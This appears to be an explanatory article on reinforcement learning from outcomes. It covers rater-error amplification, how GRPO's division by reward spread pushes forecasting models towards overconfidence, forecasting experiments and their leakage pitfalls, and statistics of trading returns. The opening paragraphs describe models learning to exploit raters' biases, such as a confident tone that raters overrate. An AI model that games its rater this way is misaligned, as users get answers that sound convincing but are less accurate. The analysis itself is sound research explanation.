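A rating is the true quality of an answer plus the rater's error. When training reinforces the highest-rated answers, it favours both good answers and overrated ones. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good answers, and the rater's errors are independent with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The top-rated answer will then be overrated by about 0.18 on average.

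If raters' errors are random, they favor a different kind of answer each time, and the model learns little from them. But if raters consistently overrate something, such as a confident tone, the model learns to provide it. More of its answers then have the trait raters overrate, so b grows. The shopping chatbots trained on immediate ratings are an extreme case. If b rises from 0.05 to 0.2 during training, the crossover falls from 100 outcomes to about six.

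*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) contrasts learned rewards, which a model can over-optimize, with proper scoring rules applied to real outcomes. Under these rules, a forecaster can't improve its expected score by choosing words that appeal to the scorer.

A model can still learn the noise in an outcome if it trains on that outcome repeatedly. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used each question only once, in chronological order, because on further passes the model overfit severely, learning what had happened instead of how to forecast. But in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec trained a model on the same laboratory results for 15 passes, and its forecasts for genes it hadn't seen were still well calibrated.

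### What subtracting the group average removes

GRPO removes some of the luck by comparing each answer with its group's average. Suppose a model's four forecasts for an event with a 70% chance of happening are 80%, 70%, 70% and 60%. The reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better.

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Minus the average, if it happens | Minus the average, if it doesn't | Expected value after subtraction |
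|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | +0.055 | −0.145 | −0.005 |
| 70% (two answers) | −0.09 | −0.49 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.065 | +0.135 | −0.005 |

The group's average reward is −0.095 if the event happens and −0.495 if it doesn't. That difference of 0.4 is luck shared by the whole group, so it doesn't help identify the best answer. Subtracting the average from each reward removes this shared luck. The 70% forecasts then get the same small positive signal whether or not the event happens, and the variance due to luck, averaged over the four answers, falls to a ninth of its original value.

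Subtraction also removes the part of the score that reflects how unpredictable the event is. Aldous writes a forecaster's expected squared error as q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where q is the true chance and p is the forecast. The first term is the same for everyone who forecasts that event, so only the second can differ between them.

The subtraction doesn't change which forecasts training favours on average. Bereket and Leskovec show that it multiplies the expected signal by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of answers, because each answer is included in the average it is compared with. With four answers, the expected signal is three-quarters of its full size.

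Some luck remains. If the event happens, the 80% forecast beats the group, and if it doesn't, the 60% forecast does. Only more events can average out this luck. Sampling 1,000 answers instead of four wouldn't help, because one outcome would still determine every answer's score.

Forecasting the same event on different dates has a similar limit. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 3,965 forecasting tasks drawn from 1,028 events. They prove that one outcome can be used to score forecasts from several dates fairly, even though the right probability changes as news arrives. But the training data contained at most 1,028 independent outcomes.

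Subtraction does even less to correct mistakes in judging individual answers. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses a judge that makes a separate random error on each answer. After subtraction, each answer keeps its own error minus the group's average error. With 16 answers, this reduces the variance of the error by only a sixteenth. If a rater marks every answer down by the same amount, the error cancels completely, but a preference for confident answers still does harm because it raises some answers above others in the same group.

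Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, measured how much noise can remain after the subtraction. They trained models to recommend films in response to requests on Reddit. An average of 5.3 people had replied to each request, and 88% of the suggested titles were each named by only one person. The existing method picked one person's reply at random and rewarded a list of recommendations for matching it. All eight lists in a group were scored against the same reply, but the choice of reply affected their rewards differently, so it still accounted for 85% of the variance in the signal after GRPO had compared the lists. In 55% of comparisons, all the lists got the same reward and the model learned nothing.

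Li and colleagues instead rewarded a title if anyone had suggested it. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, this matched the old method's results with 25% to 53% as many training steps. Developers can pool replies this way when several people have answered the same question, but not for an election, which has only one result.

The group average can also introduce bias when rewards are 0 or 1. Groups with identical rewards provide no signal, so the average matters only in mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the average in these groups makes hard questions look easier than they are and easy questions look harder. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and writes four answers, the average success rate in mixed groups is 29%. Correct answers to hard questions therefore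 get less credit than they should.

### How dividing by the spread causes overconfidence

After subtracting the average, standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates from varying too much in size between questions. For forecasts, though, it changes what the model learns. Suppose a group consists of the two forecasts from the start of this section, 70% and 90%. The 90% forecast gets these signals:

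| Signal for the 90% forecast | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| After subtracting the average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| After also dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Overconfidence is normally a bad strategy because its occasional large losses outweigh its frequent small gains. But when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the large loss becomes the same size as the small gain. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Training therefore reinforces the forecast that wins more often, even if its expected score is worse.

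Human forecasting contests have a similar problem when only the winner gets a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely and has a rival who will report 90%. An honest report wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the forecaster considers 20% likely. Reporting 95% wins if the event happens, so it raises the forecaster's estimated chance of the prize to 80%. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games described using a strategy like this, which modelled both the game results and competitors' entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

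The same paper shows that subtracting the other forecasters' average score preserves the incentive to be honest, but dividing by the sum of everyone's scores removes it. The sum depends on what happens, so dividing by it gives some outcomes more weight than others. GRPO's division by the standard deviation distorts the incentive for the same reason.

Suppose that, in a large group, the model's forecasts cluster around p with a small standard deviation d, and the event's true chance is q.

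1. If the event happens, a forecast of x earns −(1 − x)². Near p, this changes by about 2(1 − p) for each unit of change in x, so the standard deviation of the rewards is about 2(1 − p)d.
2. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast earns −x², and the standard deviation is about 2pd.
3. Dividing by these amounts gives the first outcome a weight of q/(1 − p) and the second a weight of (1 − q)/p, leaving out the shared factor of 2d. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the first outcome a weight of

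qp / (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p))

Training now pushes the model towards this number instead of q. At p = 0.7, the rewards span 0.6d if the event happens and 1.4d if it doesn't, so the division shrinks the penalty for a miss much more than the reward for a hit.

The log score gives the same target. Its standard deviations are d/p and d/(1 − p), which have the same ratio as those of the Brier score. Any smooth proper scoring rule gives this ratio, because an honest forecast is optimal only if the expected gain and loss from a slight change in the forecast cancel when p = q. The formula is an approximation for large groups whose forecasts are close together. It also requires the rewards to vary by much more than the constant that GRPO adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

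Suppose the model starts with the right answer, so that p = q = 0.7. The target is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. Once the model forecasts 0.845, the target becomes 0.927, and the next two targets are 0.967 and 0.986. Each step multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q), here 7/3, so the forecasts approach 1. In practice the forecast rises gradually, and the target rises with it but stays higher.

A model that starts with too low a forecast still overshoots the right answer. From 30%, its successive targets are 50%, 70% and 84.5%, and they keep rising. Forecasts for events less likely than not drift towards zero in the same way. Only an event with a chance of exactly 50% produces no drift.

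This problem arises only when the same answer can lead to different outcomes by chance. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics, an answer that matched the key was right every time, so the division had no second possible outcome to underweight.

### What happens with more than two outcomes?

Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with several possible answers, such as which of five candidates will win an election. They prove that subtracting the average preserves the direction of the expected update for any group of two or more. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, then in a very large group the target for outcome k is proportional to

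q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

Here q(k) is the true chance of outcome k, σ(k) is the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens, and ε is the small constant in the divisor. The target is correct only if σ(k) is the same for every outcome.

Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the standard deviation of the rewards is half as large when the favourite wins as when either of the others does, the targets are 67%, 20% and 13%, and the model becomes overconfident. If it is twice as large when the favourite wins, the targets are 33%, 40% and 27%, and the model learns to rank the second candidate first. So dividing by the standard deviation doesn't always make forecasts more extreme, but Ye and colleagues prove that it does when the more likely outcomes have the smaller standard deviations.

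Their proof compares forecasts that use the same evidence. In their system, the model searches for news before each forecast, so forecasts in the same group can use different articles. The proof doesn't cover that case exactly, and they tested it by experiment.

### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec began with artificial data, for which they knew the true probabilities. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories and gave each category a random chance of a "yes". A very simple model was trained to choose a probability between 1% and 99% for each category, with the log score as its reward. With standard GRPO, it learned to forecast 99% for every category above 50% and 1% for every category below. Without the division, its forecasts closely matched the true chances.

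They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on results from an experiment that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time. For each gene, the model had to estimate the chance that reducing its activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in the cell. The researchers tested it on genes left out of its training.

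| | Standard GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data: expected calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 |
| Artificial data: accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Gene experiment: expected calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| Gene experiment: accuracy | 67% | 68% |

Accuracy here counts a forecast as right if it is on the correct side of 50%. Moving a forecast from 70% to 99% doesn't change its accuracy, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the overconfidence. The overconfident models were also worse at ranking events by likelihood, because they gave very different events almost the same probability.

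Two other methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, PPO and RLOO, also produced well-calibrated forecasts. RLOO still compares each answer with the average of the other answers in its group, which suggests that the division caused the poor calibration, rather than the comparison within a group.

The gene results may make standard GRPO look worse than it has to be. For the other methods, the researchers used the version of the model with the best validation score. For GRPO, they used a version from the same late stage of training, although its validation score had started falling much earlier. Stopping sooner would probably have produced a less overconfident model.

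Turtel and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2025 study of real events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the Brier score as the reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. In one case, the model trained with standard GRPO reasoned that Donald Trump was extremely unlikely to say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, then gave it a probability of zero.

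Extreme forecasts can be right, since some events are almost certain, but a forecast of exactly zero for an event that could happen is a clear sign of overconfidence. In this study, removing the division also led some of the model's answers to contain gibberish or switch between English and Chinese. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such answers and trained on 100,000 more questions. This reduced the gibberish, and 13.1% of the forecasts were in the extreme ranges.

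Ye and colleagues ran the most direct test on a large model. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, with the Brier score and then separately with the log score. For each reward, they compared two runs that differed only in whether GRPO divided by the standard deviation. These are the Brier scores on later events, in a version for multiple outcomes that runs from 0 to 2:

| Reward used in training | With the division | Without the division |
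|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. The share of questions where the model's top choice was correct didn't differ significantly within either pair. Training with the division mainly hurt calibration, and the forecasts became too extreme.

Unusable forecasts, which were given the worst possible score, account for roughly half of the gap in the first row. The model trained with the division gave 121 of them out of 3,188 forecasts, compared with three for the other model. In the second row the numbers were 10 and 13, so unusable forecasts explain none of that gap. When Ye and colleagues compared the models only on questions where both gave usable forecasts, the gaps remained statistically significant.

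The division affects some tasks more than others. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* tested it with a reward for giving varied answers. The division changed the predicted mix of answers by up to 0.19, and models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the predictions for groups of four and eight. On a set of opinion-survey questions, the division made no clear difference in groups of two and worsened results only slightly in groups of four.

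In the film recommendation study, dividing by the standard deviation helped. Each reward was 0 or 1, depending on whether someone had suggested the title. With eight lists in a group, the standard deviation of such rewards doesn't vary much. It is 0.33 if one list earns the reward and 0.5 if four do. Li and colleagues warn that the division is riskier with fractional rewards. If one person out of 40 suggested a title, the division can give that single vote as much influence as a unanimous recommendation.

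For forecasts, the remedy is to subtract the average and skip the division. Turtel and colleagues did this in their 2026 comparison of scoring rules so that the size of each reward would still reflect how good or bad the forecast was. They also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, because it would have rewarded the model for staying close to its old forecasts as well as for accuracy.

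## What happened when language models were trained on resolved forecasts?

Researchers usually avoid waiting for outcomes by replaying past events with later news hidden from the model, as *Future-as-Label* did. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) ran a model through 16 months of events five times in about five days, using eight graphics processors.

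A resolver, which can be a person or a program, determines the outcome of each question. For questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, researchers can use the market's own settlement. For questions written from news articles, a language model can look up the answer. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and discarded questions that it couldn't resolve with high confidence. The forecasting model couldn't influence this resolver, but if the resolver made a consistent error, such as recording "no" whenever the news didn't mention an event, the forecasting model could still learn that error.

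### From a news article to an update

Chandak and colleagues wrote questions with short written answers, because a model with bad reasoning can easily guess right on a yes-or-no question. One asked whom Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. Their training questions stopped at April 2025, but those went through the same steps:

1. A language model reads a news article and writes up to three questions, taking each answer from the article. Here the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.
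2. A second language model checks that the article settles each question, keeps the best one and rewrites any wording that gives the answer away.
3. The model in training gets the question and up to five excerpts from articles published at least a month before the resolution date.
4. It works through the question eight times. Each attempt ends with a name and a probability that the name is right.
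5. Another language model compares each name with the recorded answer.
6. A wrong name with probability q earns −q², and the right name earns 2 − (1 − q)². This is one point for a correct answer plus a version of the Brier score in which higher is better.
7. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts and reinforces those above it.

Suppose two attempts give the right name at 40%, three give a wrong name at 20%, and three give a wrong name at 60%. The average reward is 0.26.

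| Attempts | Reward | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Right name at 40% (two) | 1.64 | +1.38 |
| Wrong name at 20% (three) | −0.04 | −0.30 |
| Wrong name at 60% (three) | −0.36 | −0.62 |

The update reinforces the reasoning that led to Svyrydenko, and it weakens the confident mistakes more than the hesitant ones.

The extra point for a correct answer matters on hard questions. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, reporting that probability earns only 0.0025 on average from the Brier part, barely more than the zero for giving no real answer. A model trained on the Brier part alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. With the extra point, the expected reward for the same guess rises to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Honest probabilities still earn the most, because the point doesn't depend on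 the stated probability. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correctness, the model became so overconfident that its Brier-type score was worse than if it had assigned zero probability to every answer.

### How much did the forecasts improve?

Turtel and colleagues tested the Polymarket model from their 2025 study on 1,265 later questions. The best version had trained on all 110,000 questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. *Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions. Its tests were 500 later questions of the same kind and 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

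| Test questions | Before training | After training | Comparison model | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202 | 0.151 |
| 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 | not reported |
| 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3-235B: 0.226 | none |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a forecaster who knows only how often events happen scores 0.25 on events with a 50% chance but 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. A set with many rare events therefore makes forecasters look better.

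Calibration also improved, with expected calibration error (ECE) falling from 0.089 to 0.062 on the Polymarket questions and from 0.218 to 0.104 on the Metaculus ones. The Polymarket model's lead over o1 was statistically significant only for the version that combined seven forecasts. A version trained with modified GRPO scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 could have been due to chance.

The market price is a much harder benchmark to beat than another model. It combines the bets of many people, some of whom know things that never reach the news, and Turtel and colleagues recorded it at the model's news cutoff. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. In a simulation, the trained model still made $52 by betting one share on every question, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster can make money even if it is less accurate than the price, because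 the result of a one-share bet depends on whether the forecast is above or below the price, not on how far.

On Metaculus questions, Qwen3-32B initially scored barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Taking the median of seven forecasts from before training improved the score only to 0.239, so averaging out random variation doesn't explain the gain from training.

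Some of that gain may come from learning how often questions resolve "yes". *Future-as-Label* didn't include a baseline that always predicts that rate. In their later comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues found that trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. But the model trained on the Brier score was the best at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't, which a general shift towards "no" wouldn't improve. Training with each scoring rule they tried improved both the Brier score and calibration on 965 test questions.

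Open-ended questions, such as who will become prime minister, provide better evidence that models learn more than base rates, because a model can't answer them correctly just by leaning towards "no". Chandak and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on 302 such questions from May to August 2025. It got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B and named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, although both are many times larger. The same training raised the accuracy of an older model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 25 percentage points.

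Chandak and colleagues checked whether the model's forecasts contradicted one another on questions that resolve as late as 2028. Their detailed results show that contradictions fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, although their summary gives 44% and 19%. But the trained model was worse than the untrained one at a basic check, giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%.

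### Training a model to find its own evidence

A forecaster also has to find the relevant news. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, fine-tuned models to forecast. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mantic's training added 7 points to a 120-billion-parameter model's Metaculus score when the model had research on each question and 3 points when it didn't. Mantic collected the research before training, so the model never learned to do its own.

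In *ALPHABET*, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to search and forecast jointly. They used *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment that replays past events and limits the model's searches to articles available on each forecast date. On each of several dates before an event resolved, the model could search, open articles and run calculations before giving a probability for each possible answer.

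The test had 797 forecasts on 230 events from March to May 2026. The model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. Splitting the probability evenly among the possible answers scores 0.771. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic that had no special training for the task, scored 0.624. The trained model's top choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%.

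To find out whether searching or judgement had improved, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that each version found and gave them to both versions to read:

| Articles | Untrained model's forecasts | Trained model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Found by the untrained model | 0.702 | 0.642 |
| Found by the trained model | 0.686 | 0.628 |

Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, while better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06. More than half of that 0.06 gain also appears when the model is given no articles. Without articles, the untrained model scored worse than it would have by assigning equal probability to every outcome, and training only raised it to about that level. Much of what the model learned was therefore to stop giving confident forecasts without evidence.

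Training on several forecast dates per event also helped. When Ye and colleagues trained on one date per event, the model scored 0.668. Using several dates improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event was settled, and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

After training, the model's forecasts were still much less accurate than the market's. The probability it assigned to the correct outcome averaged about 67% of the market's, up from 48% before training (geometric means, calculated from the log scores).

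Ye and colleagues also applied the method of Chandak and colleagues to GLM-4.5-Air. The trained model scored 0.765 on *Forecast-Dojo*, no better than before training, but it improved on a second test. It made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, because training on articles that somebody else has collected does not reward a model for continuing to search.

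### What does a lead of 0.002 show?

Afifi and colleagues also trained a small model to search, using 2,113 Polymarket questions, and tested it on 265 later ones with the market price hidden. The model costs about 5% as much to run as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It scored 0.254 and Opus scored 0.256 (lower is better), which the paper presents as finishing ahead of every frontier model tested.

The paper gives no margin of error for the gap, but MacKay's formula for the luck in a comparison provides a rough one. If the two models' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, on events with a chance near 50%, the standard error of the average gap over 265 questions is about 0.006, three times the gap. A gap of 0.002 would need about 9,600 questions to reach statistical significance. The result is better described as a tie, which is still notable given the difference in cost.

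Both models also did worse than a forecaster who says 50% every time. Afifi and colleagues scored a missing forecast as 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast, so a model that refused every question would have beaten both. They had made the test harder by removing questions with a market price below 10% or above 90%, but the remaining events were still partly predictable, since the market price scored 0.189.

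The trained model's leads over Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini models were larger, at 0.019 to 0.032, and are less likely to be due to chance. The clearest gains were over its own untrained version. After training, the model gave a usable forecast almost every time, up from 79%, and its ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

Seeing the market price affected the models' scores more than training did. With the price available, all the models scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market. Hiding it worsened the larger models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 and the small model's by about 0.04. A comparison between two forecasters therefore means little unless both could see the price or neither could.

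### Waiting for events that haven't happened yet

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on events whose outcomes nobody knew yet. At 20:00 each day, their system gave the model 500 questions expected to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. The model searched the web and made four forecasts for each question, and the system stored its searches and reasoning. At 20:30 the next day, the system looked up the outcomes, calculated the Brier rewards and updated the model.

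The forecasts were therefore about a day old when they received their rewards. On this schedule, the model had also been updated once since making them. The model makes Tuesday's forecasts half an hour before it trains on Monday's questions, so it has already changed when Tuesday's rewards arrive on Wednesday. One update makes little difference. But if outcomes took a year and the model still changed every day, the rewards would apply to forecasts from a version hundreds of updates old, and reinforcing that version's reasoning might not help the current one.

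Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, while the Brier score and calibration error fell. In a separate five-day test with at most 50 questions a day, all three models did better than their untrained versions, and in some cases better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search.

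Over five days of observation, the system discarded an average of 36% of questions because it couldn't find an answer in time. Some results were late, and some events were postponed or cancelled. At that rate, about 320 of the 500 questions each day produced a reward. The model learned nothing from events whose outcomes took two days to be reported.

Live training prevents leaked outcomes, because the outcomes don't exist yet, but a model can still copy other people's forecasts. Han and colleagues did not block the model from searching prediction markets, so part of the improvement could come from learning to look up the odds.

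### Could the model have seen the answer?

When past forecasting questions are replayed, a search engine can reveal later information even if it is restricted to earlier pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, and got prominent results about US politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. One result had the wrong date. Another was an old page about the Electoral College that probably would not have ranked highly before 2021.

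A model may also have learned facts from after its official cutoff. GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, answered that it didn't know when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that it could have guessed, since press reports in October had discussed a visit. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that telling a model to ignore later information doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify which facts are too recent.

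Researchers can reduce these leaks. Chandak and colleagues replaced the search engine with a fixed archive of news and used only articles published at least a month before each question resolved. They tested only on events after Qwen3's release, which is safer than relying on a stated training cutoff. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed pages with later dates and had another language model check the remaining pages.

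Strict filters also remove evidence that a forecaster would have had at the time. In one attempt that Afifi and colleagues published, Claude Opus 4.5 had to estimate the chance of a meeting between Donald Trump and Iran, using only information from before 11 June 2026. Two of its three searches returned nothing, and the filter rejected a Wikipedia page about the negotiations because the page contained a date one week too late. Replay can therefore understate a forecaster's skill as well as overstate it.

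### Which events become training questions?

A question's presence in a dataset of resolved questions can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a researcher in 2025 includes the question as resolved, the answer has to be "no". If a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 has already resolved, the answer has to be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary.

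The remedy is to include a question only if its answer would be known by now, whatever the outcome. Turtel and colleagues did this for their Polymarket test by keeping only questions whose original closing date had passed.

Questions written from news articles have a different bias, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even simple classifiers could get more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right.

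These shortcuts can inflate test scores, and they can also make a model worse if they appear in its training data. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues initially selected contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made their model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training improved the model once the leaked answers were removed, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

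Replay also favours events that resolve quickly. Even in *Do Your Own Research*, the questions resolved within 90 days of the forecast date. These experiments therefore provide good evidence about short forecasts but almost none about forecasts several years ahead. The accuracy of Chandak and colleagues' models gradually fell from May to August, which suggests caution about applying the findings to longer forecasts.

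### When the recorded answer is wrong

Resolvers make mistakes. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions that an AI search tool resolved, and Polymarket has also settled some questions incorrectly. A model trained with a proper scoring rule learns how often questions are recorded as "yes", and these errors push that frequency towards 50%.

Suppose an event has a 2% chance, and the resolver gets 5% of answers wrong in either direction. The record will show "yes" 6.8% of the time (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05). The model learns to give more than three times the true chance, and more data won't correct this. The effect is small for events near 50%, but it matters for rare disasters, where the difference between 2% and 7% could change a decision.

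### Learning the news instead of learning to forecast

Training on past events also teaches a model what happened. If it learns who won an election, it can use that fact to answer a question later in training about who won the primaries before it. Paleka and colleagues point out that training on questions in date order prevents this, but then the model practises only short forecasts, because it has always just learned the latest news.

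Turtel and colleagues used each Polymarket question only once because of overfitting, but Chandak and colleagues made five passes over their questions and noticed no clear difference between training in date order and in random order. Repetition may have been a bigger problem for Turtel and colleagues because their yes-or-no answers were easier to memorize than the names in Chandak and colleagues' data, but neither study tested this.

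Recent news can also distort the comparison with an untrained model. The model in *Future-as-Label* learned from forecasts made up to 30 January 2025, and its tests began on 1 February. It may have done better partly because it had learned of half a year of events that the untrained version had seen only in the articles in its prompt. Chandak and colleagues have some evidence of a more general skill, because their training also improved calibration on science and general-knowledge tests, where recent news is of little use. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends testing on questions that are still unresolved during training. This prevents test answers from leaking into training, but a fair comparison would also require giving the untrained model the same recent news.

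### Would training on expert ratings have worked as well?

These experiments compared models trained on outcomes with untrained models, larger models, market prices and fixed guesses. The comparisons show that training on outcomes is better than no training. They can't show that it is better than training on ratings, because none of the experiments trained a second copy of the same model on experts' ratings of its forecasts.

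The closest alternative is to reward a forecaster for following a rubric, a list of criteria for good research and reasoning. Han and colleagues describe Echo, a system from the company UniPat AI, as training on rubric scores in a live setting. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) takes a similar approach. Han and colleagues argue that such scores leave a gap between what the model learns and what a forecaster is for, but they didn't train the same model both ways to measure it.

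A direct test of ratings against outcomes would be fairly simple. Researchers could take one model and one set of questions, have experienced forecasters rate the model's answers using only the news available at the time, and train one copy on the ratings and another on the outcomes. They could then compare how well the two copies forecast later events. The main expense would be the experts' time, since four answers to each of 5,120 questions would need more than 20,000 ratings.

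### Why weather is easier

Weather forecasters have far more outcomes to learn from. Instruments around the world record the weather continuously, and forecasters can check a five-day forecast of a hurricane's path against where the storm went, which leaves little to dispute. Leaks are also easier to prevent, because a weather model trained only on measurements has no information about any period that its developers leave out.

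Google DeepMind's hurricane model shows what is possible under these conditions. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*).

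The official forecasts are a strong benchmark because they come from experts who can consult the best models before deciding. The market price is a similarly strong benchmark for political events, and the language models in this section all did worse than the market wherever researchers compared the two without showing the models the price. The hurricane record covers only part of one season, and forecasts of the same storm tend to be wrong together, so the exact margin could change.

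## What happened when trading models were rewarded with market returns?

Profit is easy to verify as an outcome reward because stock exchanges publish every price. But the price already reflects what other investors know, so a model needs better information or analysis to earn an excess return. Any advantage it finds will probably be small compared with the share's ordinary ups and downs, so luck makes up most of the reward.

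### How many years does it take to see skill?

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the return on cash, divided by the standard deviation of that return. Suppose a strategy beats cash by 5 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its annual Sharpe ratio is 0.5. After T years the average has a standard error of 10/√T, so its t-statistic, the average divided by its standard error, is

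t = 5 / (10/√T) = 0.5 × √T

A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2, roughly the usual threshold for significance. A strategy with a ratio of 1 needs four years, and one with a ratio of 2 needs one year.

Measuring returns every day doesn't shorten the wait. A year has about 252 trading days, so the average daily return is 252 times smaller than the annual one, while the daily standard deviation is only about 16 times smaller. Having 252 times as many observations exactly offsets the lower ratio of return to standard deviation, so the t-statistic stays the same. Making many independent bets at once does help, but bets on shares usually aren't independent, because shares tend to rise and fall together.

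Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, shows that a single year of returns is weak evidence of a model's skill. Six language models traded 56 large US stocks in 91 simulated runs covering 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. Wang estimated each run's alpha, the part of its return not explained by the market's movement or by styles such as growth stocks. A typical run's alpha had a standard error of 7.2 points a year, so a model would have needed an alpha of about 14% to reach significance, and none did. Changing only the random seed moved a model's return by an average of 5.2 points, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

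### Picking the best of many worthless strategies

A backtest runs a strategy on past prices. A researcher who backtests many strategies and keeps the winner has the same problem as the judge of a large forecasting tournament, because the best record may be pure luck. Over one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. These are the average results for the best of several independent worthless strategies:

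| Strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, one-year backtest | Best Sharpe ratio, five-year backtest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

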